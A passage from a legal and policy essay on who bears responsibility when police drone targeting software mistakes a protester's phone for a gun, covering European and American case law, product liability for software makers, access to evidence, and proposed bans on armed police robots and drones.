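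The objection therefore largely succeeds for police targeting aids. But a commander who accepts a small risk of error after careful tests may have done nothing wrong, and the man with the phone would still have lost an eye. For such cases, Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to accept responsibility for what an autonomous machine does. If a police chief signed such an agreement before each deployment, the victim would know whom to ask for an explanation, and the chief would have a strong reason to demand better tests. But the chief would still not deserve blame for a false cue that nobody could have prevented.

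Ordinary policing has accountability gaps too. In March 2018, police in Sacramento, California, killed Stephon Clark after mistaking his phone for a gun, and the district attorney brought no charges. Software might make such cases easier to investigate, because a drone can record the video, the software's cue and the moment of the shot.

Software can spread mistakes more widely than individuals do. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (Adensamer and Klausner, 2021) contrasts the "retail bias" of individuals with the "wholesale bias" of automated systems. In its example, a caseworker with an odd prejudice deals with about 3,000 people a year, while software with the same prejudice could affect up to 900,000 in an organisation of 300 caseworkers. Likewise, an officer who is too quick to see guns endangers the people he or she meets, while a detector with the same fault endangers people under every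 drone that runs it. Disciplining individual operators would not fix the detector, which supports the paper's argument for putting more responsibility on the organisation.

The hardest objection to answer is that the operator could always decline to fire. A remote officer is in no personal danger, and if four seconds are too few to recognise a phone, the officer can hold fire. The rules on necessity also favour holding fire. An officer who is free to refuse therefore keeps some responsibility, even with little time and poor information.

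This does not clear the agency. Participants in the experiments with random advice about whether to kill could also have refused the advice, but they usually gave way. Anyone planning a system for hundreds of operators could predict that many of them would do the same. If an agency relies on operators to refuse bad advice when it has good reason to expect that they won't, it is responsible for the shots that follow.

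### What the state owes the injured man

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty in this area, entitles anyone whose rights a state violates to an effective remedy. Human Rights Watch explains that states must investigate violations, prosecute the gravest ones, such as arbitrary killings, and provide reparations, which can include compensation, rehabilitation and guarantees that the violation will not happen again. A failure to investigate can itself breach the treaty.

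Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons systems would undermine this right. If nobody intended or foresaw an unlawful killing, it would be hard to hold anyone responsible, so the law would neither deter future killings nor give the victim's family the satisfaction of seeing someone punished. The argument is weaker when an operator approves each shot, because investigators then have a human decision to examine. But victims may still lack the money and technical information to sue, and the software may not show why it labelled a phone a gun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to assign responsibility afterwards.

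Human Rights Watch warns that operators may take more risks with autonomous weapons if they expect programmers and manufacturers to bear the responsibility. Adding an approval button can also lead makers and commanders to take more risks, if they expect the operator who presses it to be held responsible.

Some accountability gaps have little to do with software. In Haiti, the UN office saw no sign of an investigation into the drone deaths. When a government does not disclose who flew a drone or who gave the order, families can be left without an answer, however much control the operator had.

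The man with the phone could receive compensation without anyone determining who was at fault. To explain his injury, the police would have to produce the picture the officer saw, the detector's error record and the name of whoever set the four-second limit. If they name only the officer, they can discipline the officer and keep flying the same drone with the same limit.

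## Who can be held legally liable

The man who lost an eye because software mistook his phone for a gun could bring a case against the officer who fired, the commander, the police agency or state behind them, and the company that made the targeting aid. The officer can cite the software's error as the reason for an honest mistake, and the commander can argue that the officer made the decision to fire. The error is closer to evidence of fault in the cases against the agency or state and the company, because they chose, tested or built the software.

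### The Gibraltar shootings

The most useful precedent is the European Court of Human Rights' *McCann and others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), although it involves no software. On 6 March 1988, soldiers from the Special Air Service, a British army special-forces unit, shot dead three members of the Provisional IRA in Gibraltar. The authorities had expected the three to bomb a military ceremony two days later, and the soldiers were there to help local police arrest them. The soldiers' superiors had told them that the suspects had parked a car bomb in the town, that any of the three could set it off with a hidden button, and that they would probably do so if challenged.

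When the soldiers closed in, the suspects moved their hands in ways that looked like reaching for a button. The soldiers fired until all three were dead, hitting them 29 times in total. None of them had a gun or a detonator, and there was no bomb in the car.

The court judged the soldiers and the operation separately. It accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot to save lives. Force can be lawful if it rests on an honest belief that seemed valid "for good reasons" at the time, even if the belief turns out to be wrong. The soldiers' own actions therefore did not violate the right to life. But the court found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated that right in how the authorities planned and controlled the operation. They had let the suspects cross the border although they had photographs of them and an arrest team nearby. They had also made too little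 allowance for errors in their intelligence, and had passed that intelligence to soldiers trained to keep shooting until a suspect was dead.

One of those errors resembles the way a targeting aid hides uncertainty. A bomb-disposal adviser, Soldier G, looked over the parked car from the outside and noticed its aerial seemed out of place. He was not an expert in radio communications or explosives, and his assessment meant little more than that he could not rule out a bomb. He reported a "suspect car bomb", but the soldiers heard there definitely was one. The court concluded that the authorities had passed on working hypotheses "as certainties", which made lethal force almost unavoidable.

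The nine dissenting judges agreed with the majority about the soldiers but thought it had judged the planners with hindsight. In their view, the authorities had to act on incomplete information and could reasonably assume the worst about a large bomb. The narrow vote makes the case a weak guide to how much care is enough, but the court has kept examining planning as well as the shooting itself. It awarded the families no damages because the dead had intended to plant a bomb, a reason that would not apply to a peaceful protester.

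### How far the comparison with a cue goes

The red box does not show how confident the detector was, so the officer may honestly believe the box is correct, just as the soldiers believed their briefing. Under *McCann*, a court could ask who chose to leave the confidence level off the display, who set the threshold and who allowed the officer only four seconds. The court in *McCann* required the authorities to take "the greatest of care" in evaluating information before giving it to soldiers trained to kill. Here, that would mean testing the detector before connecting it to a weapon.

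Planners who rely on detection software have a weaker excuse than the authorities in Gibraltar had. Those authorities were guessing about one event, while an agency that flies the same detector over many crowds can measure its error rate beforehand. The dissenters' complaint about hindsight has little force if the agency knew the rate or could easily have found it out. The danger is also usually smaller than in Gibraltar, where the authorities feared a bomb that could have killed everyone in a car park and badly injured people in a nearby school and old-people's home.

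The comparison works less well for the officer. The soldiers saw the suspects' hands move, and other witnesses confirmed it, but an officer who has only a red box has seen nothing firsthand. Whether the officer had "good reasons" then depends, like moral blame, on the software's error rate and what the officer knew about it. The court has not ruled on a shot fired because of such a cue, so it is unclear whether an officer may trust software as readily as a superior's briefing.

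Lawyers could also question Soldier G, who admitted at the inquest that his expertise had limits. For a detector, they need its scores, settings and test results instead.

A police force can be convicted over a mistaken identification even if no individual officer is. In July 2005, officers in London shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, after a surveillance team confused him with a man who had tried to bomb the Underground the day before. Prosecutors charged no officer, but in 2007 a jury convicted the force of a health and safety offence, and the judge fined it £175,000. In *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation in the decision not to prosecute individuals. It held that the main question about an officer's belief is whether it was honest and genuine. To decide whether the officer really held the belief,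 a court can consider how reasonable it was from the officer's position.

### Suing or prosecuting the officer

In Europe, national law determines whether the officer is personally liable, and criminal and civil courts may reach different answers. In England, an honest belief in the need for self-defence can defeat a criminal charge even if the belief was unreasonable. In a civil claim the belief must also be reasonable, as the House of Lords held in *Ashley v. Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008), where an officer had shot an unarmed man during a raid. A jury could therefore acquit an officer who sincerely but unreasonably trusted a bad detector, and a civil court could still order the police to pay.

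American courts start by asking whether the force was reasonable. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), police stopped a diabetic man who had hurried out of a shop, and injured him while ignoring explanations that he needed sugar. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable seizures, requires force to be objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene. Courts weigh the seriousness of the suspected crime, any immediate threat, and whether the person is resisting or fleeing, and they must allow for split-second decisions. Good intentions do not excuse unreasonable force, so an officer who relied on a targeting aid must show more than sincere trust in it.

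In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a rule that limited this inquiry to the moment of danger, so courts must also consider the events that led up to it. A claimant can therefore ask why the officer did not zoom in earlier or give a warning. The agency's four-second limit could still help the officer, because a reasonable officer at the same controls would have had no more time.

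The claimant must also show that the police "seized" him, which can be difficult if they were clearing a crowd. In *Nelson v. City of Davis* (2012), a federal appeals court in California held that police had seized a student when a pepper ball they fired to break up a party permanently damaged his eye. In *Dundon v. Kirchmeier* (2023), another appeals court granted officers immunity for their use of force at a 2016 pipeline protest in North Dakota, because it was not clear at the time that force used to disperse a crowd counted as a seizure. The man with the phone has a better argument than someone caught in drifting gas, because the officer aimed at him. Without a seizure, he would have to show that the officer's conduct "shocks the conscience", and an honest mistake almost never meets that standard.

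Even if the shot was unconstitutional, qualified immunity protects the officer from damages unless existing law had made its illegality clear to every reasonable officer. Courts usually look for an earlier case with closely similar facts. The man could rely on the general rule that police may not shoot a peaceful person in the face with a sponge round, but the officer would reply that no case dealt with software marking someone as armed. The first officers to fire on such cues would therefore have a stronger immunity defense because the technology is new. Since *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), judges may also grant immunity without deciding whether the force was lawful, which can leave the next victim without a precedent too.

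### Reaching the commander

A commander is rarely liable just for being in charge. A claimant would have to prove the commander's own fault, for instance that the commander set a four-second limit on the operator's review after reading reports that the detector confused phones with guns. In the United States, *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) limits constitutional damages claims against supervisors to violations they committed themselves, and supervisors can also claim qualified immunity.

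Under the doctrine of command responsibility in international criminal law, commanders can be liable if they knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine covers crimes such as genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, so it would rarely apply to a protest. It is also hard to apply to mistakes, because if an officer's honest belief means that the shot was not a crime, the commander had no crime to prevent or punish.

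In the Menezes case, the jury convicted the London police force but added that the officer in command was not personally culpable. A targeting aid could make this outcome more common, because the commander can blame the software for the identification and the officer for the shot. A written order setting the threshold or time limit would be much better evidence against the commander than the commander's rank.

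### When a European state must justify an injury

The European Court of Human Rights' *Tsaava and Others v. Georgia* (2025) is the best European authority on an eye injury at a protest. In June 2019, police in Tbilisi fired about 800 rubber bullets over three to four hours at a demonstration of some 12,000 people, part of which had tried to storm parliament. Of the 26 people who brought the case, 20 had injuries from rubber bullets, and some had permanently lost an eye or their sight.

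The court required Georgia to prove that the force used against each injured person was strictly necessary and proportionate. Pointing to violence elsewhere in the crowd was not enough. The court accepted that some officers might have been justified in firing at violent demonstrators in the heat of the moment, but Georgia had not shown that this explained any of the applicants' injuries. A government defending the shot at the man with the phone would therefore have to explain why the officer fired at him. A saved image of the red box might help show that the officer acted honestly, but it would also lead the court to ask why the state had armed a drone that produced such mistakes.

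The judges also set out minimum requirements for national laws on rubber bullets and similar projectiles:

- Police may use them only as a last resort against a genuine and imminent threat to life or limb.
- They must aim at a particular person and minimise the danger to that person's life and health.
- They may not use rounds that release several projectiles or contain metal.
- They must give a warning unless this is clearly unfeasible.
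- Officers must have training in the medical risks as well as the weapon.
- A strict chain of command must control the weapon's use as far as possible.

The shot in the example would probably fail at least the warning requirement, since a remote officer can usually wait. The court also relied on earlier judgments that require detailed rules for each kind of less-lethal weapon, so a general duty to act proportionately is not enough. By that reasoning, a European state that uses tear gas from a drone under its old rules for hand-thrown canisters may be at fault even if its pilots aim well. The drone drops in Tirana could raise this question.

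*Unjustified use of force and rubber bullets in dispersal of protest* (2025), a press release from the European Court of Human Rights, reports that Georgia must pay four applicants €75,000 or €85,000 each for financial losses, plus further sums for other harm. The court held that money was not sufficient redress without measures to ensure accountability. After more than five and a half years, investigators had not identified the officers who used excessive force or the people who ordered it. The court told Georgia to examine the legal basis, planning and execution of the dispersal operation, and whether those in charge of it were responsible. If police used a drone in such an operation, a case that considered only the drone operator's responsibility would not meet that standard.

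### The duty to investigate at a border

The European Convention applies the same duties to border guards. On 22 September 2014, two Greek coastguards near the island of Pserimos ordered a motorboat carrying 14 people to stop. Its pilot fled and collided with their vessel. The coastguards fired seven warning shots and then 13 shots at the engine. One bullet hit Belal Tello, a Syrian man, in the head, and he died in December 2015.

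The European Court of Human Rights' *Alkhatib et autres c. Grèce* (2024) records that the two coastguards later gave conflicting evidence at the pilot's trial. The man who fired said they had been certain that the boat was carrying migrants. The commander said they had thought it was empty apart from the pilot, and would not have fired at the engine if they had known people were inside.

According to the English summary of the European Court of Human Rights' *When firing several times at a motorboat transporting individuals illegally towards Greece* (2024), the crew that fired on the boat had a duty to check for passengers even if they saw only the pilot, because smugglers commonly carried passengers on that route. The same reasoning applies readily to targeting aids. An operator whose screen shows one boxed figure in a boat or a crowd must still consider who else might be there, especially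 if the detector is known to miss people.

Greece also failed to investigate properly. Nobody ordered a ballistics report to trace the bullets, a forensic report on Tello's wound or a detailed examination of both boats. The prosecutor closed the case without mentioning that a criminal court had acquitted the motorboat's pilot of endangering life. The European court found violations in both the shooting and the investigation, and awarded the family €80,000. In a drone shooting, the equivalent of the ballistics report would be an examination of the detector's scores and settings at the moment of the shot.

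Poor evidence can protect a state from the most serious finding. In 2015, a Greek coastguard fired a shot that killed a boy on a yacht carrying 94 migrants near Symi. In *Almukhlas et Al-Maliki c. Grèce* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights treated the claim of excessive force as unproven, but found that Greece had violated the right to life by planning the operation badly and failing to investigate it effectively, according to the Council of Europe's *ECtHR rules in three migration-related cases Involving Belgium, Greece and Serbia*. As in *McCann*, the family could win on planning without proving that the man who fired had used unnecessary force. Geraki Trimi (2025), in *Asking migrants to document their killing*, criticises the court for not finding the force excessive.

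A more recent case concerned Venezuelans who reached the Dutch Caribbean island of Curaçao by boat in 2019. Guards fired rubber bullets at close range during a scuffle while moving some of the Venezuelans between detention facilities, according to the European Database of Asylum Law's *Excessive use of force and lack of effective judicial review in detention*. In April 2026, the court found by six votes to one that the force used against three of them was unlawful, and unanimously that no effective, independent investigation had taken place, according to the Council of Europe's *European Court of Human Rights finds violations concerning treatment and detention*.

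These judgments do not ensure that national courts will resolve an injured person's claim. In February 2014, border officers at the Spanish enclave of Ceuta fired at least 145 rubber bullets in 21 minutes as people tried to swim around a seawall. At least 14 people died. ECCHR's *Survivor with loss of vision after deadly Spanish border operation files complaint*, written by lawyers supporting one of the survivors, reports that he felt something hit his eye and permanently lost its sight. An investigating judge closed the Spanish proceedings three times, and the survivor has now taken his case to the UN Committee Against Torture.

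### Frontex

Frontex, the EU's border agency, often works alongside national guards, so a person harmed in a joint operation may not know whom to sue. The European Court of Human Rights cannot hear a case against Frontex, because the EU has not joined the European Convention. In practice, a claim for damages in the EU's own courts is the only judicial remedy against the agency, as Verfassungsblog's *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2026) explains.

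On 18 December 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, made claims against Frontex easier. One case concerned a Syrian couple and their four children, whom Greece and Frontex had sent to Türkiye in 2016, days after the family said they wanted asylum. A lower court had dismissed their claim, reasoning that Frontex did not decide who should be returned. The Court of Justice ruled that Frontex had its own duty to check that a written return decision existed for each person, and that it can also be liable, alongside the member state, for rights violations during the flight (*Joint return operations*, 2025).

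The second case came from Alaa Hamoudi, a Syrian who says Greek officers abandoned him at sea in 2020 while a surveillance plane working for Frontex flew overhead. The court accepted that someone in his position can rarely gather full proof. If he offers enough initial evidence, the lower court must help obtain the evidence Frontex holds. The judges largely set aside both dismissals and sent the cases back, according to eucrim's *ECJ rules on Frontex obligations in joint return operations and pushbacks*. As of March 2026, Frontex had not been held liable for involvement in pushbacks, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Restoring the Equality of Arms in Pushback Litigation* (2026).

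Neither case involved a weapon. If a Frontex drone wrongly flagged a boat as armed and a national patrol then fired on it, a claimant would have to show that Frontex broke a duty of its own, such as checking the alert, and that this breach contributed to the injury. The return-flight ruling makes it harder for the agency to argue that it only provided technical support.

### American cities and federal border agents

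The man with the phone can sue an American city under Section 1983, a federal civil rights law, but only if the city's policy or custom caused the violation. The Supreme Court set this condition in *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978). A city has no qualified immunity. If the city set the detector's threshold and the four-second limit for every flight, those settings look much more like a policy than one officer's bad habits do.

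A city is usually not liable if its officer did not violate the Constitution, as the court held in *City of Los Angeles v. Heller* (1986). If a jury decides that the officer reasonably believed the red box, the claim against the city will probably fail too. American law differs most from *McCann* on this point, because in that case the state was still liable even though the soldiers had made an honest mistake. Some states also allow claims for battery or negligence, though their immunity rules vary.

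Section 1983 does not normally cover federal agents such as the Border Patrol. For decades, people sued such agents under *Bivens*, a 1971 decision that allowed some damages claims directly under the Constitution. Two border cases have almost closed that route:

- *Hernández v. Mesa* (2020) arose after an agent in Texas shot a 15-year-old boy who was on the Mexican side of the border. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court refused his parents a damages claim, citing foreign relations and border security.
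- *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) concerned an innkeeper near the Canadian border who said that an agent had pushed him to the ground on his own property. The court refused his excessive-force claim too, and pointed to the Border Patrol's internal complaints procedure as an alternative.

In *Goldey v. Fields* (2025), the Supreme Court again declined to extend *Bivens*, this time to a prisoner's claim that federal guards used excessive force. *Graham* still defines which force is unconstitutional at the border, but a person injured by a federal agent can rarely use it to win damages from that agent.

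Someone injured on American soil can sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which makes the government liable for many wrongs that its employees commit at work. But the government keeps its immunity for many policy choices, and it might argue that choosing a detector or setting its threshold was such a choice. This immunity could matter when an officer blames a machine for a mistake. In *Martin v. United States* (2025), FBI agents had raided the wrong house in Atlanta, and the agent in charge blamed his GPS device. The Supreme Court revived the family's claim but left a lower court to decide whether the immunity applied.

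The Act does not cover injuries suffered abroad, so someone an agent shoots across the border can do little more than request a prosecution or complain to an international body. In 2025 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found the United States responsible for the death of Anastasio Hernández Rojas, a Mexican man whom border officers had beaten and shocked with a Taser near San Diego in 2010. The United States does not treat the commission's findings as binding. European law gives more protection to people shot across a border. In *Andreou v. Turkey* (2009), the European court held Turkey responsible for shooting a woman outside the territory it controlled in Cyprus, because its forces had fired at a crowd from close range.

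### The maker of the software

EU Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and expressly treats software as a product. Injured people can claim even if they did not buy or use the product. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so most drones already in use fall under older rules, though a substantial upgrade can bring one under the new rules.

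The man with the phone would have to prove his injury, a defect and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect. One false cue does not prove a defect, since no detector is perfect. An unusually high error rate for phones, or a display that hides low scores, would be better evidence. A manual that discloses the error rate might help the maker, but a warning alone cannot make an unsafe product safe, and the man had no chance to read the manual.

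The officer's mistake would not reduce what a liable manufacturer owes the injured person, although the manufacturer could try to recover part of the money from the police. The manufacturer may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes that defence. If police fit a launcher to a surveillance drone that was not designed to carry one, they may count as the manufacturer of the modified product. This could apply to drones like those in Haryana, which the government had presented as survey tools.

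American product liability comes mainly from state law, but a company that supplies the federal government can sometimes avoid liability under *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). In that case, a Marine pilot had drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards, as the military had specified. The defence applies if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the supplier told the government about the dangers it knew of.

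The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al* (2026) limits this protection for contractors. A soldier who suffered brain injuries in a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan sued the bomber's employer for failing to supervise him. The court voted six to three to let the claim go ahead because the military had neither ordered nor authorised that failure. It also confirmed that *Boyle* generally gives no protection for a stock model, or for a defect that the government's specifications don't address.

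If the Border Patrol ordered a particular threshold after the maker had warned of false alarms, the maker might be protected. The maker's defence would be much weaker if the agency had bought a standard drone and left the factory setting unchanged. A city police force is not a federal buyer, so its supplier could hardly use the defence.

### Who holds the evidence

All these claims depend on records that the injured person does not have. The police usually hold the video, the radio traffic and the officer's report. The maker is more likely to hold the test results, the training data and the software version history. Either may have set the threshold, and the cue history may be on a server that the maker runs for the police. An update can replace the software within weeks, and an expert may then be unable to reproduce the mistake.

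The European Court of Human Rights partly solves this problem by making the state justify injuries its police caused. In *Tsaava*, it reasoned that the state has far better, and sometimes exclusive, access to the evidence about a police operation. But the claimant must first connect the injury to the state, and someone hit from the air may not even know which agency owned the drone. The court's *Key cases 2025* (2025) includes one person who proved an unlawful expulsion from Greece and an Afghan minor whose claim failed for lack of initial evidence.

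Governments may also withhold documents. In *Alkhatib*, Greece cited the confidentiality of its rules for intercepting boats, and the family's side had to give the court a copy. In *Tsaava*, the applicants complained that Georgia had blacked out so much of its police plan that nobody could review it accurately. A maker could similarly call its threshold a trade secret, and the police could call it a tactical secret.

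Under the EU's product liability directive, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, once a person has presented a plausible claim. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the maker can try to rebut this. A court can also presume a defect or causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. These powers apply to companies sued under the directive, so the man would need other rules to obtain the video from the police. EU data protection law lets him ask the police for the personal data they hold about him, which could include the label "armed". They may refuse in order to protect an investigation, and his request would not cover the threshold, which is not his personal data.

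American courts give claimants wide access to an opponent's documents, but usually only after the claim survives an early attempt to dismiss it. The man may therefore have to describe the software's failure convincingly before he has seen its records, and judges often delay disclosure while they consider an officer's immunity. A federal court can impose its harshest penalties for lost data only if it finds that the other side meant to deprive him of the data. State public-records laws may give him access to some records earlier. In *Castañares v. Superior Court* (2023), a California appeals court rejected a city's argument that all its police drone videos were automatically exempt from disclosure.

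His lawyer should therefore write to both the police and the maker within days, demanding that they preserve evidence. The Albanian ombudsman's request to the Tirana police for drone footage, radio traffic and orders is a good model. If the case involves a targeting aid, the demand should also cover the confidence scores, the threshold, the software version and every cue the officer saw or rejected that day.

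### The phone case in Europe and the United States

The table assumes that the man was peaceful, that a city or national police officer fired within four seconds of the false cue, and that the agency had never measured how often its software confused phones with guns. It also assumes that the maker supplied a standard drone after 9 December 2026.

| Defendant | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
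| Officer | National law decides; an honest belief in the cue may prevent a conviction | Must have used unreasonable force in violation of clearly established law; the cue supports immunity |
| Commander | Liable only for personal fault, such as ignoring known errors | Liable only for the commander's own violation; may also have immunity |
| State or city | Must justify the shot at this man; the lack of testing counts against it | Liable if its policy caused a violation; usually not if the shot was reasonable |
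| Maker | Liable for a defect without proof of negligence; must disclose evidence | Depends on state law; the federal contractor defence is unlikely to apply |

In Europe, the man's best claim is against the state, because he can win without proving the officer lied or acted carelessly. The case could still take years. The *Tsaava* judgment came six and a half years after the protest. In the United States, his best claim may be against the maker, if he can prove the detector was defective. A claim against the city would be strongest if the shot was clearly unreasonable, for example if the phone was plainly visible on the officer's screen.

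If a Border Patrol agent fired at someone during a protest on the American side of the border, that person could probably sue only the United States and the weapon's maker. If the person were standing a few metres away in Mexico, they would also lose the claim against the United States.

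## Rules to ban armed drones or make human control checkable

A lawsuit starts after someone is hurt, and the police and the manufacturer hold much of the evidence. Lawmakers can act earlier, either by forbidding police to arm drones or by allowing it on conditions that an outsider can check. Most of the American bills take the first approach. The European Union's AI Act takes a version of the second, although it regulates software, not weapons.

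A ban on armed drones and rules that make human control checkable address partly different problems. A ban can stop police from dropping gas from a drone, but it doesn't cover an unarmed drone whose software directs an armed officer to the wrong man.

### The Massachusetts bill

H.5444 in Massachusetts has advanced further than any other American proposal. The bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), would make it a crime for anyone to knowingly make, sell, possess or operate a robot or drone that carries a weapon. Its definition of a weapon includes chemical irritants and "kinetic impact projectiles" as well as guns and explosives, so it would cover a tear-gas drone like the one in Chandigarh. A first offence would carry at least 18 months in custody. The bill would also forbid anyone, including police, to use a robot to physically restrain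 a person, which would rule out a robot dog that fires nets.

Police could still use an armed robot to dispose of explosives, to train and run tests, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*, a law firm's summary, describes the last exception as covering "emergency situations involving imminent threats", but the bill's wording is narrower because it allows only the destruction of property. The Dallas police robot of 2016 would not have qualified, since officers meant its explosive charge to kill a man. A case would be harder to decide if police blew open a wall and killed the gunman behind it, because a court would have to determine what the charge was for.

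The bill exempts the Massachusetts National Guard, so Guard troops whom the governor sends to a protest could fly armed drones that the police beside them could not. The bill does not exempt the Border Patrol, but it would probably not stop a federal agency, because states can rarely prosecute federal officers for carrying out their federal duties. It is also unclear whether the bill covers a gun turret bolted to a tower, like those in the West Bank. Under the bill, a "robotic device" must be capable of "locomotion, navigation, movement or flight", and a turret moves only its barrel.

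Anyone harmed by a violation could sue for damages and recover legal fees. Every quarter, each police agency would have to report every use of an armed robot, with its time, target, purpose and permitted reason, and whether a court had authorised it. The state would publish the reports once a year. But police would not have to report what the software had flagged, who approved the action or how long that person had to decide, so the reports would not show whether the operator had more than nominal control.

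The Daily Hampshire Gazette reported that the House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1. It then went to the Senate Committee on Ways and Means, where a related Senate bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025), was also waiting at the end of June. Mintz had suggested that the Senate might add the measure to a large economic development bill. The Senate passed its version of that bill on 23 July, and the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026) announced that it includes AI rules meant to prevent catastrophes. Formal sessions ended on 31 July 2026.

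There is no report of a Senate vote on H.5444 itself. According to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026), neither chamber held a recorded vote in the last full week of November. The legislature can still pass bills in informal sessions until early January, but a single member's objection can usually block a bill there. An earlier version failed in the 2023–24 session, and this one will probably have to be refiled too.

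### California, San Francisco and New York

Elsewhere, lawmakers have disagreed mainly about whether a ban should apply to the police. In 2024, California's legislature unanimously passed Assembly Bill 2681, a ban on armed robots, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Mintz reports that Newsom objected because the bill would have restricted useful police robots and the ability to use robotic force in some circumstances.

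In late November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police kill with a robot as a last resort, if lives were at risk and a senior officer authorised it. The police had in mind robots carrying explosive charges, as in Dallas. Har and Lauer (2022), in *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'*, cited the Dallas case as the first of its kind. A week later, after protests, the supervisors reversed the decision and banned the use of robots to kill, as Governing describes. The ban covered only deadly force, so it did not rule out less-lethal weapons, the kind that police have put on drones.

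New York has three proposals, which differ more than their titles suggest. The State Senate's *An Act to amend the executive law* (2025), or S3049, would forbid police to use a robot with any weapon, including one meant to cause "nonlethal injury". Its definition of a robot is broad enough to include a remotely flown drone. It would also forbid police to use robots for surveillance, which would ground nearly every police camera drone in the state. This would stop police from using unarmed drones to guide armed officers, but it also gives every agency with a drone programme a reason to oppose the bill.

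A rival bill, S3133, would ban armed robots and drones in civilian hands but exempt the police and the military, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. In New York City, Councilmember Jennifer Gutiérrez introduced a bill in April 2026 to stop the city's police from using armed robots. It would also forbid any use of a robot that is "substantially likely" to injure someone, according to intro.nyc's *Prohibiting the police department from using a robot armed with a weapon* (2026). But Gutiérrez said it would not apply to drones, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*. The department's policy already bars it from arming robots, so the bill would turn an internal rule into law without covering drones, which other police forces have armed.

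| Rule | What police could not do | Main gap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts H.5444 | Use an armed robot or drone against a person | National Guard exempt | Passed the House; no Senate vote reported by early December 2026 |
| San Francisco policy | Kill with a robot | Less-lethal weapons | Adopted in December 2022 |
| New York S3049 | Arm a robot, risk injury with one, or use one for surveillance | None for weapons, but it also bans camera drones | In committee since January 2026 |
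| New York S3133 | Nothing, because it exempts police | Police | In committee since January 2026 |
| New York City Int. 871 | Use an armed robot, or use one in a way likely to injure | Drones | In committee |

*Regulating Police Robots* (2023), an academic paper, offers a way to avoid some of these gaps. It distinguishes four police uses of robots: first response, force, law enforcement and proactive policing. A rule about force would apply to any robot used that way, whether it flies, rolls or swims, and whether its maker sold it as a weapon or a camera.

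### Arguments for a ban

The Electronic Frontier Foundation has campaigned against armed police robots since 2021. In June 2026 it asked lawmakers to cover drones and robots in the same rule, forbid every kind of bodily harm, including harm from pepper spray and Tasers, and stop cities and states from buying armed machines. The purchase ban matters because a police force that already owns an armed drone will find it easier to argue for an exception during the next emergency.

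The main argument is mission creep, in which police acquire equipment for extreme situations and gradually use it in ordinary ones. EFF's campaign against the San Francisco policy cited unarmed examples, such as military-grade drones flying over protests. There is now better evidence. Haryana's drones went from surveying and crop monitoring to dropping tear gas in less than a year, and Los Angeles flew drones it had presented as an emergency service over peaceful protests. Both cases suggest that a promise about a drone's purpose is weak protection unless it is legally binding, though neither proves that police would use a Taser drone bought for hostage-takings at a demonstration.

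A ban is also easier to enforce than a standard of human control. Anyone can see a launcher under a drone, and a purchase order for one is easy to check. An inspector needs videos, software settings and a lot of time to find out whether an operator really judged each target. The advantage is smaller when police can attach and remove the launcher in minutes, but they still have to buy and load it, and people can photograph what falls from it.

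Even an operator in full control of a drone cannot keep tear gas released over a crowd away from bystanders. This is a further argument against using drones this way, and it does not depend on mission creep.

Public opinion has stopped some plans without a statute. In New Orleans, community groups blocked a police policy that might have allowed armed drones, according to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal's summary of an article by the news site CalMatters. The International Association of Chiefs of Police also opposes armed drones because of public opinion, but its guidance is not binding on police forces.

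Virginia bars its police from deploying weaponised drones, and section 363 of a 2018 federal aviation law forbids anyone to fly a drone armed with a "dangerous weapon" unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises it. Guariglia (2026), writing for EFF in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, therefore goes too far in saying that Americans have no laws protecting them from armed police drones. But the federal law defines a dangerous weapon as one readily capable of causing death or serious injury, and lawyers could argue over whether a tear-gas canister qualifies. Someone at a protest in a state without its own ban would have to rely on that argument, or on the FAA refusing permission.

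### What companies have promised

Where the law is unclear, manufacturers' policies may decide whether police can buy an armed drone. In June 2022, the police supplier Axon, formerly Taser International, announced that it was developing a Taser drone for use in schools. Nine days earlier, a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A few weeks before the announcement, Axon's AI ethics board had voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of such drones with police. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project.

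The board's vote was only advisory, and the company went ahead with the announcement anyway. The resignations that followed worked, at least for a time. An outside reviewer who can delay a purchase or ground a drone has more influence than one who can only threaten to resign.

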